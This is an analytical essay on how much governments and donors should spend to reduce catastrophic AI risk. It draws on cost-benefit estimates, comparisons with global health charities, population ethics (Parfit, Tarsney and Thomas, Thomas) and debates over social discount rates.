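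This is no reason to give up on AI safety, because the baseline uses a very pessimistic assumption about small budgets. If removing a quarter of a percentage point of risk takes a year's GDP, the first $10 billion removes only about 0.0001 pp, a fifteenth of the reduction needed under Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. Jones assumed this rate rather than measured it. The first few billion dollars might do far more, since they would fund the most promising research, while a year's GDP would also have to fund everything else.

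Jones has kept to his larger figures. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones also told Gilson that he could not give the exact number, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That weaker claim is much easier to defend, because it depends only on the first billions spent being reasonably effective.

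Other economists have reached even larger figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to be sure that advanced AI is safe. The planner would sacrifice 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and about a quarter to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later.

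These results depend on the assumption that safe AI would make consumption grow by 30% a year, so the planner is protecting a very rich future. The planner also looks ahead without limit, while this section asks only about people alive now. The sums are what complete safety would be worth. Growiec and Prettner do not estimate how much safety a dollar can buy, so their figures do not show that anyone could usefully spend a quarter of the world's consumption on AI research.

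### Does the price of a life apply to extinction?

All the calculations for governments assume that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that the usual price of a life is a guide to what people would pay. She points out that the price comes from risks such as car and aeroplane accidents, which kill some people while society carries on.

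Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless one. She puts the cost of this work at a generous $3 billion. She guesses that it has halved the ten-year risk of an impact that would devastate the country, a reduction of 0.0012 percentage points. This is equivalent to saving about 4,000 American lives at $0.75 million each, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's paper.

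The low figure could mean that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths. Chevalier also suggests that the public may want more protection but be unable to judge whether the government is doing enough about a very unlikely event. A 2023 survey she cites supports this explanation, since only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Judging the spending would be even harder for AI, because experts disagree about the risk itself.

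The AI work could still be worth funding at the asteroid price of $0.75 million per American life. With Shulman and Thornley's other cautious inputs unchanged, spending $10 billion would break even if it cut the decade's AI risk by about 0.014 percentage points. That is about 1.4% of that risk on Ord's estimate, which is a harder target than before but not an absurd one.

A government may also hesitate because it cannot keep the benefit for its own citizens. If American research makes AI safe, people in every country are safer, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay. Chevalier adds that if the United States slowed its own AI development, other countries might respond by taking more risk. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefit as an opportunity, because governments that split the cost can afford more. A measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage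 points is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

### What a donor could do instead

A donor can also pay to save lives in the developing world, an option that a government protecting its own citizens does not consider. In a reply to Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a pseudonymous post about Jones's paper, one reader pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life there for about $5,000. Jones's figure of $10 million per life is 2,000 times as much.

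With 8 billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by 1 percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. Saving that many through global health, at $5,000 per life, would cost $400 billion. AI safety is therefore a better use of a donor's money if it can achieve that reduction for less. The table compares this limit on what a donor should pay with the government's limit.

| Who pays | Most they should pay for a 1 pp cut | Cut that $10 billion must achieve |
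|---|---|---|
| US government, Shulman and Thornley's less cautious inputs | $16 trillion | 0.0006 pp |
| US government, their cautious inputs | $6.5 trillion | 0.0015 pp |
| US government, their cautious inputs with Chevalier's asteroid price | $0.7 trillion | 0.014 pp |
| Donor who can save a life for $5,000 | $0.4 trillion | 0.025 pp |

The first three rows concern a catastrophe that kills five people in nine, and the last concerns extinction. On the cautious inputs, the government should pay 16 times as much as the donor for the same reduction in risk, even though it counts only Americans. This is because the government compares AI safety with other ways of protecting Americans, which are expensive, while the donor compares it with the cheapest ways of saving anyone.

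The same estimate of what AI safety achieves can therefore justify government spending without making AI safety a donor's best option. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk. If returns did not diminish, $10 billion would lower the risk by about 0.01 percentage points, several times the reduction the US government would need to justify the spending on the cautious inputs. But saving each present life would cost $12,500, so a donor would do better to buy bednets.

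AI safety is much more cost-effective if the risk is higher. If the risk is 1% and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, saving a present life costs $1,250. If the risk is 10%, it costs $125. A donor who accepts Ord's estimate and thinks the guess about effectiveness is roughly right can prefer AI safety without caring about future generations. But the guess matters as much as the risk, and if the donor thinks the money would do only a hundredth as much, the cost goes back up to $12,500 per life.

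Some figures that donors use can be mistaken for evidence of effectiveness. Funders concerned with existential risk have discussed paying $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point cut in that risk, which would save present lives for $125 to $1,250 each. This was a proposal about how much they should be willing to pay, given the money they had. It does not show that any project can cut the risk at that price.

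The estimates of effectiveness in these calculations are judgements or assumptions. A donor who chooses the project with the highest such estimate may be choosing the one whose supporters have overestimated it most. Donors therefore have a reason to require AI safety to look several times better than global health, though it is hard to say how many times.

### Diminishing returns

A donor's next dollar may do far less than the field's first dollar did, partly because precautions can make each other less useful. In Shulman and Thornley's example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points,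 but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25 points.

Diminishing returns affect both tests, and Greaves and Tarsney model them by assuming that every doubling of spending buys the same benefit. Suppose that doubling the whole field's budget for a decade lowers the risk by 0.01 pp. On the figures in the table, a donor should stop adding money once the field spends about $580 million a year. The US government, on its cautious inputs, should continue until the field spends about $9.3 billion a year. Both limits would be ten times higher if a doubling cut the risk by 0.1 pp, so the amounts are only illustrations. But because the government's limit is higher, there can be a long period in which governments should spend more on AI safety while donors who count only present lives should give elsewhere.

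It is hard to tell how close the field is to the donor's limit because the published figures are old or rough. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, citing Ord's estimate for 2020. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Growiec and Prettner still use a spending figure of about $50 million for 2020 and a count of about 400 people working on the problem in 2022, though they acknowledge that the count has surely risen. Impatient_Longtermist wrote in October 2025 that funding was more than three orders of magnitude too low. Measured against the low end of Jones's range, about $290 billion a year, that implies spending of less than $290 million a year.

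Government funding does not seem to be filling the gap. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that the 2026 US budgets maintained spending on asteroid defence but cut spending on AI risk. If spending on AI safety is still in the low hundreds of millions, an additional dollar may do a lot of good. But donors should also consider how much others will give over the coming years, since a large increase would make their own gifts less valuable.

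Returns may not diminish at first. In a young field, early money pays for training researchers and finding out which questions are worth asking, so later grants may achieve more. Some past work may also not have reduced the risk. Both possibilities make it harder to infer the value of the next dollar from the size of the budget.

### When the risk arrives

The donor has so far treated a risk spread over a century as if it threatened everyone alive today. But many of these people will die of other causes before the danger comes, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. If someone would otherwise live for another 40 years, preventing her death this year saves all 40. If the disaster is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 100 years, preventing it saves her only 8 years on average, because there is a 60% chance that it would have come after her death.

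This makes reducing a risk spread over a century worth about a fifth as much to her as reducing the same risk this year. A donor who thought AI safety saved a present life for $1,250 would have to treat the cost as $6,250, which is more than the $5,000 for global health. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an earlier estimate of this kind, points out that the risk per year is probably lower now and higher later, which would reduce the value further. Global health also has an advantage if the donor counts years of life, because malaria charities mostly save young children, who have more years left than the average person.

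The adjustment is small if the danger comes soon. If the risk is spread evenly over the next ten years, the same person would gain 35 years on average instead of 40. According to Jones, many experts put the risk over the next decade at 0.3% or more. If $1 billion removes 1% of a 0.3% risk, it saves the life of someone alive now for about $4,200, or about $4,800 after adjusting for age, which makes AI safety and bednets roughly equally cost-effective. A donor who thinks the decade's risk is 3% would find AI safety about ten times as cost-effective as bednets. A donor who expects no danger before 2080 would choose bednets unless AI safety spending were far more effective than assumed here.

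How heavily a donor discounts later risks also depends on which people they count. Someone who cares only about people who exist today will give almost no weight to a disaster in 100 years. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* describes another view, which counts everyone who will exist whatever we do, including people not yet born. On that view, the deaths of everyone alive in 100 years would still matter, but the loss of the generations who would have come after them would not.

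## How much does the answer depend on population ethics?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. A person's views on it largely determine how much the loss of humanity's future adds to the case for AI safety.

In a much-discussed example from *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

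With 8 billion people alive, the war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds another 80 million. On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive now, the first 7.92 billion deaths are therefore 99 times as bad as the last 80 million. On the total view, the last 80 million deaths are also bad because they prevent all future lives. If there would have been 100 trillion of those, the smallest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, the last 80 million deaths are more than 12,000 times as bad as the first 7.92 billion. This comparison assumes that 80 million survivors would eventually rebuild. If they could not, the war that kills 99% would already have prevented most future lives.

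### The total view and critical levels

On the total view, ten people at wellbeing level 5 are worth as much as five people at level 10, where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On this view, people have a very strong reason to prevent extinction if the future would contain more happiness than misery, and a strong reason to improve a future that will exist anyway.

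The main cost of the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However good the lives in some population are, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit showed how hard this is to avoid. His argument, with numbers added, starts from 10 billion people at level 100:

1. Add another 10 billion people at level 50, who live elsewhere and affect nobody. It is hard to claim that it would have been better if they had never lived.
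2. Bring everyone to level 80. The worse-off half gains 30 each and the better-off half loses only 20, so this looks like an improvement.

There are now twice as many people, all of them worse off than the original 10 billion were. Anyone who counts both steps as improvements can repeat them in the same proportions. After 20 rounds there are about 10^16 people at a level of roughly 1.

Critical-level views avoid this result by setting a bar. Adding a person improves the world only if her welfare is above a critical level c, so

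value = (average welfare − c) × number of people

If c is 10, a population at level 1 is bad however large it is. But on this view, adding a life worth living can still make the world worse. Adding a million people at level 5 counts as −5 million, while adding 100,000 people in misery at level −20 counts as −3 million, so creating the miserable people would be less bad. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that drawbacks of this kind are arguably worse than the repugnant conclusion.

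On a critical-level view, the case for preventing extinction depends on how good the future would be. If the critical level c is 10, a future of 100 trillion people at wellbeing level 12 is well worth saving. If those people were at level 8, that future would be worse than extinction, even though their lives would be worth living. Improving a future that will exist anyway is as valuable as on the total view, because c makes no difference when the number of people stays the same.

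### Averages and large populations

The total and critical-level views are additive, which means that the value each life adds doesn't depend on who else exists. A vast future matters so much on these views because the value of all its lives adds up. The average view isn't additive. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, 10 billion people live at welfare level 1. Raising them all to level 2 brings the average to 2, while adding any number of new people at level 1.5 keeps it below 1.5. So on the average view, it is better to help the existing people than to create even trillions of new ones at level 1.5.

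Tarsney and Thomas's main result is that this difference fades when there is a large "background population", meaning people or animals whom the choice does not affect. Suppose that N such beings have average welfare c. Adding n people at level w changes the average by

n × (w − c) ÷ (N + n)

When N is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes, so the effect is proportional to n × (w − c). This is the critical-level formula, with the background average as the critical level. Suppose the example also includes a quadrillion past animals at an average level of 0.5. Creating a trillion people at level 1.5 now raises the overall average about 100 times as much as helping the 10 billion does.

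They prove similar results for views on which extra lives add less and less value as the population grows. Several egalitarian theories come to resemble additive theories that give extra weight to the worse off. Another egalitarian theory instead becomes extreme, often ranking tiny benefits to badly off people above enormous benefits to people only slightly better off.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is large enough to make extinction matter substantially more on the average view. In recent history the Earth has held quintillions of insects and other animals at any one time. But the background has to be large compared with the future at stake. A quintillion (10^18) animals would far outnumber 100 trillion future people, but not the 10^24 future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. A defender of the average view might also refuse to count animals, or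 deny that beings no one can now affect should determine what people ought to do. Tarsney and Thomas reply to both objections, but anyone who still holds either one has much less reason to think that extinction matters more.

### Person-affecting views

Person-affecting views agree that failing to create happy people is no loss, but they differ over whose interests count.

A presentist counts only people who are alive now. She has reason to prevent extinction for their sake, and might even favour building advanced AI sooner if it could cure their diseases. She has no reason to care about the quality of the far future. An objection to this view is that it implies a policy would be no worse for ruining the lives of children born next year.

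Necessitarians count only the people who will exist no matter what anyone chooses now. This group shrinks quickly over future generations, because who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and present choices change that timing. Parfit illustrates the resulting non-identity problem with a society that uses up its natural resources. People now live slightly better, and people in later centuries live much worse, though their lives are still worth living. If the society had conserved its resources, different people would have been born in those later centuries. Depletion is therefore worse for no one, yet it seems clearly wrong.

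Parfit insisted that there must be a moral objection to depletion, but admitted that he had not found the principle behind it. He wrote that we should, if possible, keep the problem from officials deciding on nuclear energy, because he thought they were more likely to decide rightly if they falsely believed that the victims of a future disaster would have been better off under a different policy.

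Decisions about AI raise the same problem. A world under an AI-backed dictatorship and a world that avoided one would soon contain entirely different people. On a necessitarian view, almost no one alive in 2300 would count, so it would hardly matter which world came about.

Wide person-affecting views solve this by ignoring identity. If 100 trillion people will live either way, a wide view pairs each person in one future with someone in the other and compares their welfare, so preventing a dictatorship matters about as much as on the total view. But each pair contains two different people, so it is no longer clear for whom the dictatorship is worse. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) finds it awkward to explain why people must create the happier of two populations if they need not create anyone.

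### The asymmetry between happy and miserable lives

Many people who see no duty to create happy people still think it wrong to create miserable ones. Philosophers call this combination the asymmetry. The usual explanation is that a miserable person has a complaint against whoever created her, while a person who never exists has no complaint.

Taken strictly, this reasoning favours extinction, because any large future population will include some bad lives. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In one of Thomas's cases, someone can create Eve, whose welfare depends on a coin toss. She will have an excellent life at level 100 if the coin lands heads or tails, and a slightly bad one at −1 if it lands on its edge. A rule to minimise expected harm forbids creating her, because there is a tiny chance that she will be harmed and missing out on a good life does not count as harm. The same rule would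 forbid having almost any child. Thomas proposes instead that people may create a life that is good in expectation, because its likely happiness can justify the risk even though it cannot create an obligation.

Thomas then works out four complete theories, which differ on two points. On "soft" theories, creating happy people can justify a cost to existing people, while on "hard" theories it cannot. On "wide" theories, people ought to create the happier of two groups of the same size, while on "narrow" theories they need not if everyone's life would be worth living.

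To compare the theories, Thomas imagines a future that will probably be great, with 10^20 people, but has a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of being "drab". The drab future is just as populous, but its lives are barely worth living on average and some are bad. The present generation can do nothing, make a sacrifice to replace extinction with the great future, or make the same sacrifice to replace the drab future instead. On the narrow, soft theory, it may make either sacrifice but may not do nothing. It has no duty to prevent extinction for its own sake, but the drab future contains so many bad lives that making the sacrifice to avoid them is better than doing nothing.

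Thomas's formulas for the other three theories also imply that the present generation must replace the drab future rather than do nothing. On the hard theories, the present generation may not make even a small sacrifice to prevent extinction if the only gain is that happy people will exist. This doesn't count against AI safety, because extinction in Thomas's example kills nobody now alive, while an AI disaster that caused extinction would kill everyone.

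In a talk on the paper, Thomas concluded that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, and that many of them require sacrifices from people today.

### Extinction compared with a bad future

Suppose that if all goes well, 100 trillion people will live at welfare level 10. An AI disaster could instead cause extinction, a stagnant regime in which 100 trillion different people live at level 2, or a cruel regime in which they live at level −5. The table shows the loss per future life, excluding everyone alive now.

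| View | Extinction | Stagnant regime | Cruel regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Critical-level view, with c at 4 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Wide view with the asymmetry | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Narrow view with the asymmetry | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Presentist or necessitarian view | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The views differ most on extinction. On the critical-level view, the stagnant regime is worse than extinction, even though its people have lives worth living. On the wide view, the future people lost to extinction are given no weight, but both regimes are as bad as they are on the total view.

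Even the narrow view can give the far future most of the weight. If extinction kills 8 billion people at welfare level 10, people alive now lose 80 billion units. The cruel regime takes 5 units from each of 100 trillion people, or 500 trillion in total, which is more than 6,000 times as much. On these numbers, someone who holds the narrow view has more reason to prevent the regime than to prevent extinction, even if the regime is a thousand times less likely and equally hard to prevent. So rejecting the total view does not by itself lead to the catastrophic-risk case.

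Greaves and MacAskill also think the case for AI safety can hold without the total view. They dismiss narrow views as implausible because such views treat populations of different people as incomparable. That dismissal is rather hasty, since Thomas regards the narrow, soft theory as the most theoretically natural of the four. But people who hold that theory still have to care about the cruel regime.

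Someone who rejects the catastrophic-risk case on population ethics alone would have to say that even enormous misery in the far future counts for little or nothing. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone creates severe theoretical problems, which are probably worse than those of accepting it. Wilkinson thinks a sceptic would do better to dispute longtermism's empirical claims.

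### Reasons that do not depend on future welfare

A person who gives no weight to the happiness of future people may still want humanity to survive. Parfit pointed to people who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community. Extinction would be extremely bad on their view because the highest achievements would come in later centuries. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord offers three other grounds:

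- Duties to the past: each generation inherits knowledge, institutions and unfinished projects, and may owe it to earlier generations to pass them on.
- Civilisational virtue: if one thinks of humanity as a single agent, gambling with its whole future shows a lack of prudence and patience.
- Cosmic significance: humanity may be the only species in reach that can understand the universe or act for moral reasons.

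These are good reasons to take extinction seriously, but they do not clearly make preventing it the top priority. On the total view, the loss doubles if the future population doubles, whereas a debt to one's ancestors does not grow in this way. Thomas allows that reasons unrelated to welfare might require people to choose survival, but not if it meant sacrifices anywhere near as large as those the total view implies.

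A donor can estimate how much weight these grounds would need to justify prioritising AI safety. Suppose again that AI safety saves a present life for $12,500, compared with $5,000 for global health. If the donor thinks that ending the human story is as bad as the 8 billion deaths, and counts it in addition to them, the cost falls to the equivalent of $6,250 per life, and global health is still the better option. For AI safety to be ten times as cost-effective as global health, ending the human story would have to be 24 times as bad as the deaths. Someone devoted to the arts and sciences might believe that, but it does not follow from a debt to ancestors or from the value of prudence.

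Some of these grounds apply to AI more strongly than others. The appeal to virtue is stronger for AI than for asteroids because people are creating the danger themselves. The appeal to cosmic significance may be weaker, since AI systems that replaced humanity might also be able to understand the universe.

### What the public thinks

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the first two or the last two differed more in badness. The researchers classed those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

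The main study randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, and a second study repeated it with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
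| Survivors have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit expected, most participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked without a reminder of the long-term future. The reminder raised the share who did from 23% to 50%. This suggests that many people had overlooked the long-term future rather than judged it unimportant, although a reminder may also hint at the answer that researchers expect. Half of the British participants who saw the reminder still did not find extinction uniquely bad.

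The rise to 77% is harder to interpret because that version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may have mattered more to some of them than future happiness. There is also little sign that the public holds the total view. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to neutral. People who work on or support reducing existential risk differ sharply from the public. Among 28 who named it as their most important cause and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad on the plain question.

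*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66% and 70% of people in three American and Chinese samples thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first two are closer to the reasons Parfit and Ord describe than to an appeal to the sum of future happiness.

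Most people in these surveys treated extinction as a serious problem but not the most important one. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another American sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's highest priority.

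Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This group's median threshold for human extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among the others. But when participants had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing problems such as healthcare and education, the two groups gave extinction about the same priority.

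## Should harms to later generations be discounted?

A person can accept that future people matter and still give them less weight because they live later. Economists give later benefits less weight whenever they compare costs and benefits in different years. At a discount rate of 3%, they divide a benefit arriving t years from now by 1.03^t, so a life saved in 200 years counts as about 0.003 of a life saved today. Whether it is sensible to discount lives this way depends on the reasons for choosing 3%.

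### Three reasons to discount

The usual starting point is a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption (the goods and services people use), δ is pure time preference (the rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later), g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

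In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 0.5% for δ, 1.25 for η and 1.5% for g. The formula then gives about 2.4%, before they adjust it for risk. Growth accounts for most of that rate, and pure time preference for only 0.5 percentage points.

People run together three reasons for discounting:

- **Later people may be richer.** This is the term ηg. It is a good reason to value a pound less if it goes to someone in 2226, but that person loses as much by dying as anyone does now.
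- **Later people may not exist.** If humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, Growiec and Prettner note, that risk simply adds to the discount rate. The adjustment reflects how likely the future people are, and implies nothing about how much they matter.
- **Their welfare comes later.** Only this is pure time preference.

Discounting the monetary value of future lives can give a very different result from discounting the lives themselves. Freeman and Groom want officials to convert health benefits into money and then discount them like any other benefit, but they would accept a default in which the value of health rises by about 2% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, a life is then in effect discounted at about 1% a year. At that rate, a life in 200 years counts as 0.14 of a life today, about 50 times as much as when the 3% rate is applied to the life itself.

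The growth term can also be negative. If a disaster left later generations poorer than we are, g would fall below zero, and a pound would do more good for them than for us.

### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones. Henry Sidgwick had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, viewed impartially, when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit extended the argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) by comparing time with space. Nobody thinks a death matters 1% less for every mile between the victim and the person who caused it. Distance in space or time may correlate with things that do matter, such as uncertainty, but then one should account for the uncertainty directly.

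Compounding strengthens the objection. In Parfit's example, at a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

Defenders of pure time preference reply that morality need not be impartial. Parents may put their own children first, and the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999) that a generation may likewise favour itself. Philosophers call such concern agent-relative because it depends on who is choosing. Cowen and Parfit accept some partiality but doubt that it yields a discount rate. Someone may care less about her great-grandchildren than about her children, but people born in 500 years and in 1,000 years are equally strangers to her. Her concern should therefore level off, whereas a constant discount rate drives it towards zero. They also think that partiality may justify not helping strangers, but does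 not justify inflicting grave harm on them. A disaster caused by a technology people chose to build looks more like inflicting harm than failing to help.

Whether concern for strangers in the far future levels off or keeps falling makes a great difference. If it never fell below 1% of concern for people today, 100 trillion future lives would still count for as much as a trillion present lives, or 125 times the number of people now alive.

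Another argument for pure time preference is that people demand a return for waiting, and a democratic government arguably ought to respect that. But a market interest rate also reflects expected growth and risk, and the people who set it are mostly deciding about their own lives. Future generations cannot trade in today's markets. Growiec and Prettner list myopia and the fear of one's own death among the possible sources of impatience, and neither shows that a later person's welfare is worth less. Freeman and Groom say that good evidence about how people value society's future is scarce. They keep δ at 0.5%, based on the best available evidence and expert opinion, and acknowledge that it is zero under some approaches to welfare.

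The most serious argument for a positive rate concerns sacrifice. Suppose that every pound invested earns a constant return R for ever, and that people save so as to maximise total welfare over time. They should then save this share of their income:

s = (R − δ) ÷ (ηR)

With η at 1.25 and no pure time preference (δ), the share of income to be saved is 80%, whatever the return on investment. With δ at 2% and a return of 5%, it falls to 48%. Arrow regarded such demands as a reason to reject strict impartiality between generations. Diminishing returns to investment or a higher η would lower these figures, but the present generation could still be required to give up nearly everything it has for a very long line of descendants.

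Cowen and Parfit answer that this argument confuses the value of a benefit with the duty to provide it. If no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, we can say so directly without discounting the value of later lives. This seems right, because a limit on sacrifice would excuse people from saving 80% of their income but not from spending a fraction of 1% of it to prevent a disaster. A discount rate, by contrast, can permit a generation to ignore an enormous future harm that it could prevent very cheaply.

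### Near dangers and distant ones

The table discounts welfare itself at each rate, as pure time preference would. The last column shows the discounted value of a constant level of welfare that continues forever, expressed as a number of years of that welfare.

| Yearly rate | Weight of a death in 10 years | In 50 years | In 200 years | Value of an endless stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% | 200 years |
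| 2% | 82% | 37% | 1.9% | 50 years |
| 3% | 74% | 23% | 0.3% | 33 years |
| 7% | 51% | 3.4% | 0.0001% | 14 years |

These weights remove almost all of the longtermist case if humanity stays on Earth at roughly its present size. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest scenario amounts to about 100 million births a year for a million years. At a 2% discount rate, all those births count for as much as 50 years of births today, or 5 billion lives. If the far future starts after 100 years, it accounts for only about 700 million of those lives, fewer than a tenth of the people alive today. At 7%, the far future counts for fewer than 2 million lives.

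Discounting weakens the longtermist case much less if the future population becomes enormous soon. Greaves and MacAskill's scenario of digital life throughout the Solar System has 10^23 lives per century. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a population of that size would still outweigh everyone now alive if it arose within about 1,500 years. Someone who discounts the future can therefore dismiss the longtermist case only if they also think such populations are very unlikely or very distant.

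The case for reducing catastrophic risk still holds under discounting if the danger is near. A disaster ten years away keeps 82% of its weight at an annual discount rate of 2%, and about half even at 7%. Halving the benefit matters little when estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more.

If a danger is 50 years away, the discount rate can decide whether preventing it is worth the cost. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of their package's benefit, $646 billion, assumes a 7% rate and a catastrophe at the end of a decade. If the same deaths came 50 years from now, the benefit would fall to about $43 billion, roughly a ninth of the package's cost. At a 2% rate it would be about $470 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Both figures count every American alive at the time, and would be lower if only people alive today counted. A government that was sure it had 50 years could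 also put off much of the spending, though some research may need an early start.

The choice of discount rate therefore matters most to people who expect advanced AI to arrive late. Growiec and Prettner collect forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI will be able to do every economically valuable task better than humans. A death in 2047 counts for about 66% as much as a death today at a 2% discount rate, but only 24% as much at 7%. A catastrophe might also come years after the technology does.

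### The rates governments use

The British government's discount rates are in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending. The rate has been 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018 the Treasury has limited these calculations to 125 years, excluding any benefit from year 126 onwards. In September 2026, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, the Treasury announced that it would cut the 3.5% rate to 3%, with full details to follow at the budget on 28 October.

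The old 3.5% rate consisted of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for "catastrophic risk". Freeman and Groom say the 1% combined existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If all of it were extinction risk, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. They keep the 1% but justify it instead as an allowance for most public projects bringing the greatest benefits when the economy is doing well.

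Freeman and Groom recommend a lower discount rate for projects that bring the most benefit in a disaster. They call these projects social insurance, and give pandemic preparedness and preventing the largest terrorist attacks as examples.

| | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Weight of a benefit in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Book before the cut | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | 25% |
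| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | 52% |

They do not discuss AI. A plan for containing an AI disaster already under way would seem to qualify for the lower rate, which is justified because help is worth more to people who have become poor. Research that prevents the disaster is a less obvious fit, because its benefits would come in a world that was still prosperous.

The rates decline over time because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a benefit in 200 years has on average about 7% of its weight today, nearly all of it from the 1% case. A constant rate of about 1.3% would give the same weight, while the average of the two rates, 3%, would give only 0.3%.

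The same arithmetic applies to someone who is unsure about pure time preference itself. If she is 90% confident that the right rate is 2% and 10% confident that it is zero, and she averages the weights that the two rates give to future lives, then 100 trillion future lives count as about 10 trillion. Philosophers disagree about whether to average moral views like this, because the result depends almost entirely on a view she thinks is probably false.

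US policy on discount rates has moved back and forth. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on cost-benefit analysis, used rates of 3% and 7%. The American Action Forum, a think tank, described the first as society's time preference and the second as the average pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 OMB replaced these with a default of 2%, up from 1.7% in its draft, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which brought back the two earlier rates. Economists have continued to debate the revision. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports a revision with some caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

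### Discounting in a model of AI doom

Growiec and Prettner use a discount rate to ask how much extinction risk humanity should accept in return for faster growth. Their planner acts for everyone and maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) × M(t) dt

over all future time. C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the welfare it produces, M(t) is the probability that humanity still exists, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts welfare. Whatever people do not consume goes into new capital. Time starts when AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and government. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever. With one, it grows by between 5% and 40%, and the main example uses 30%.

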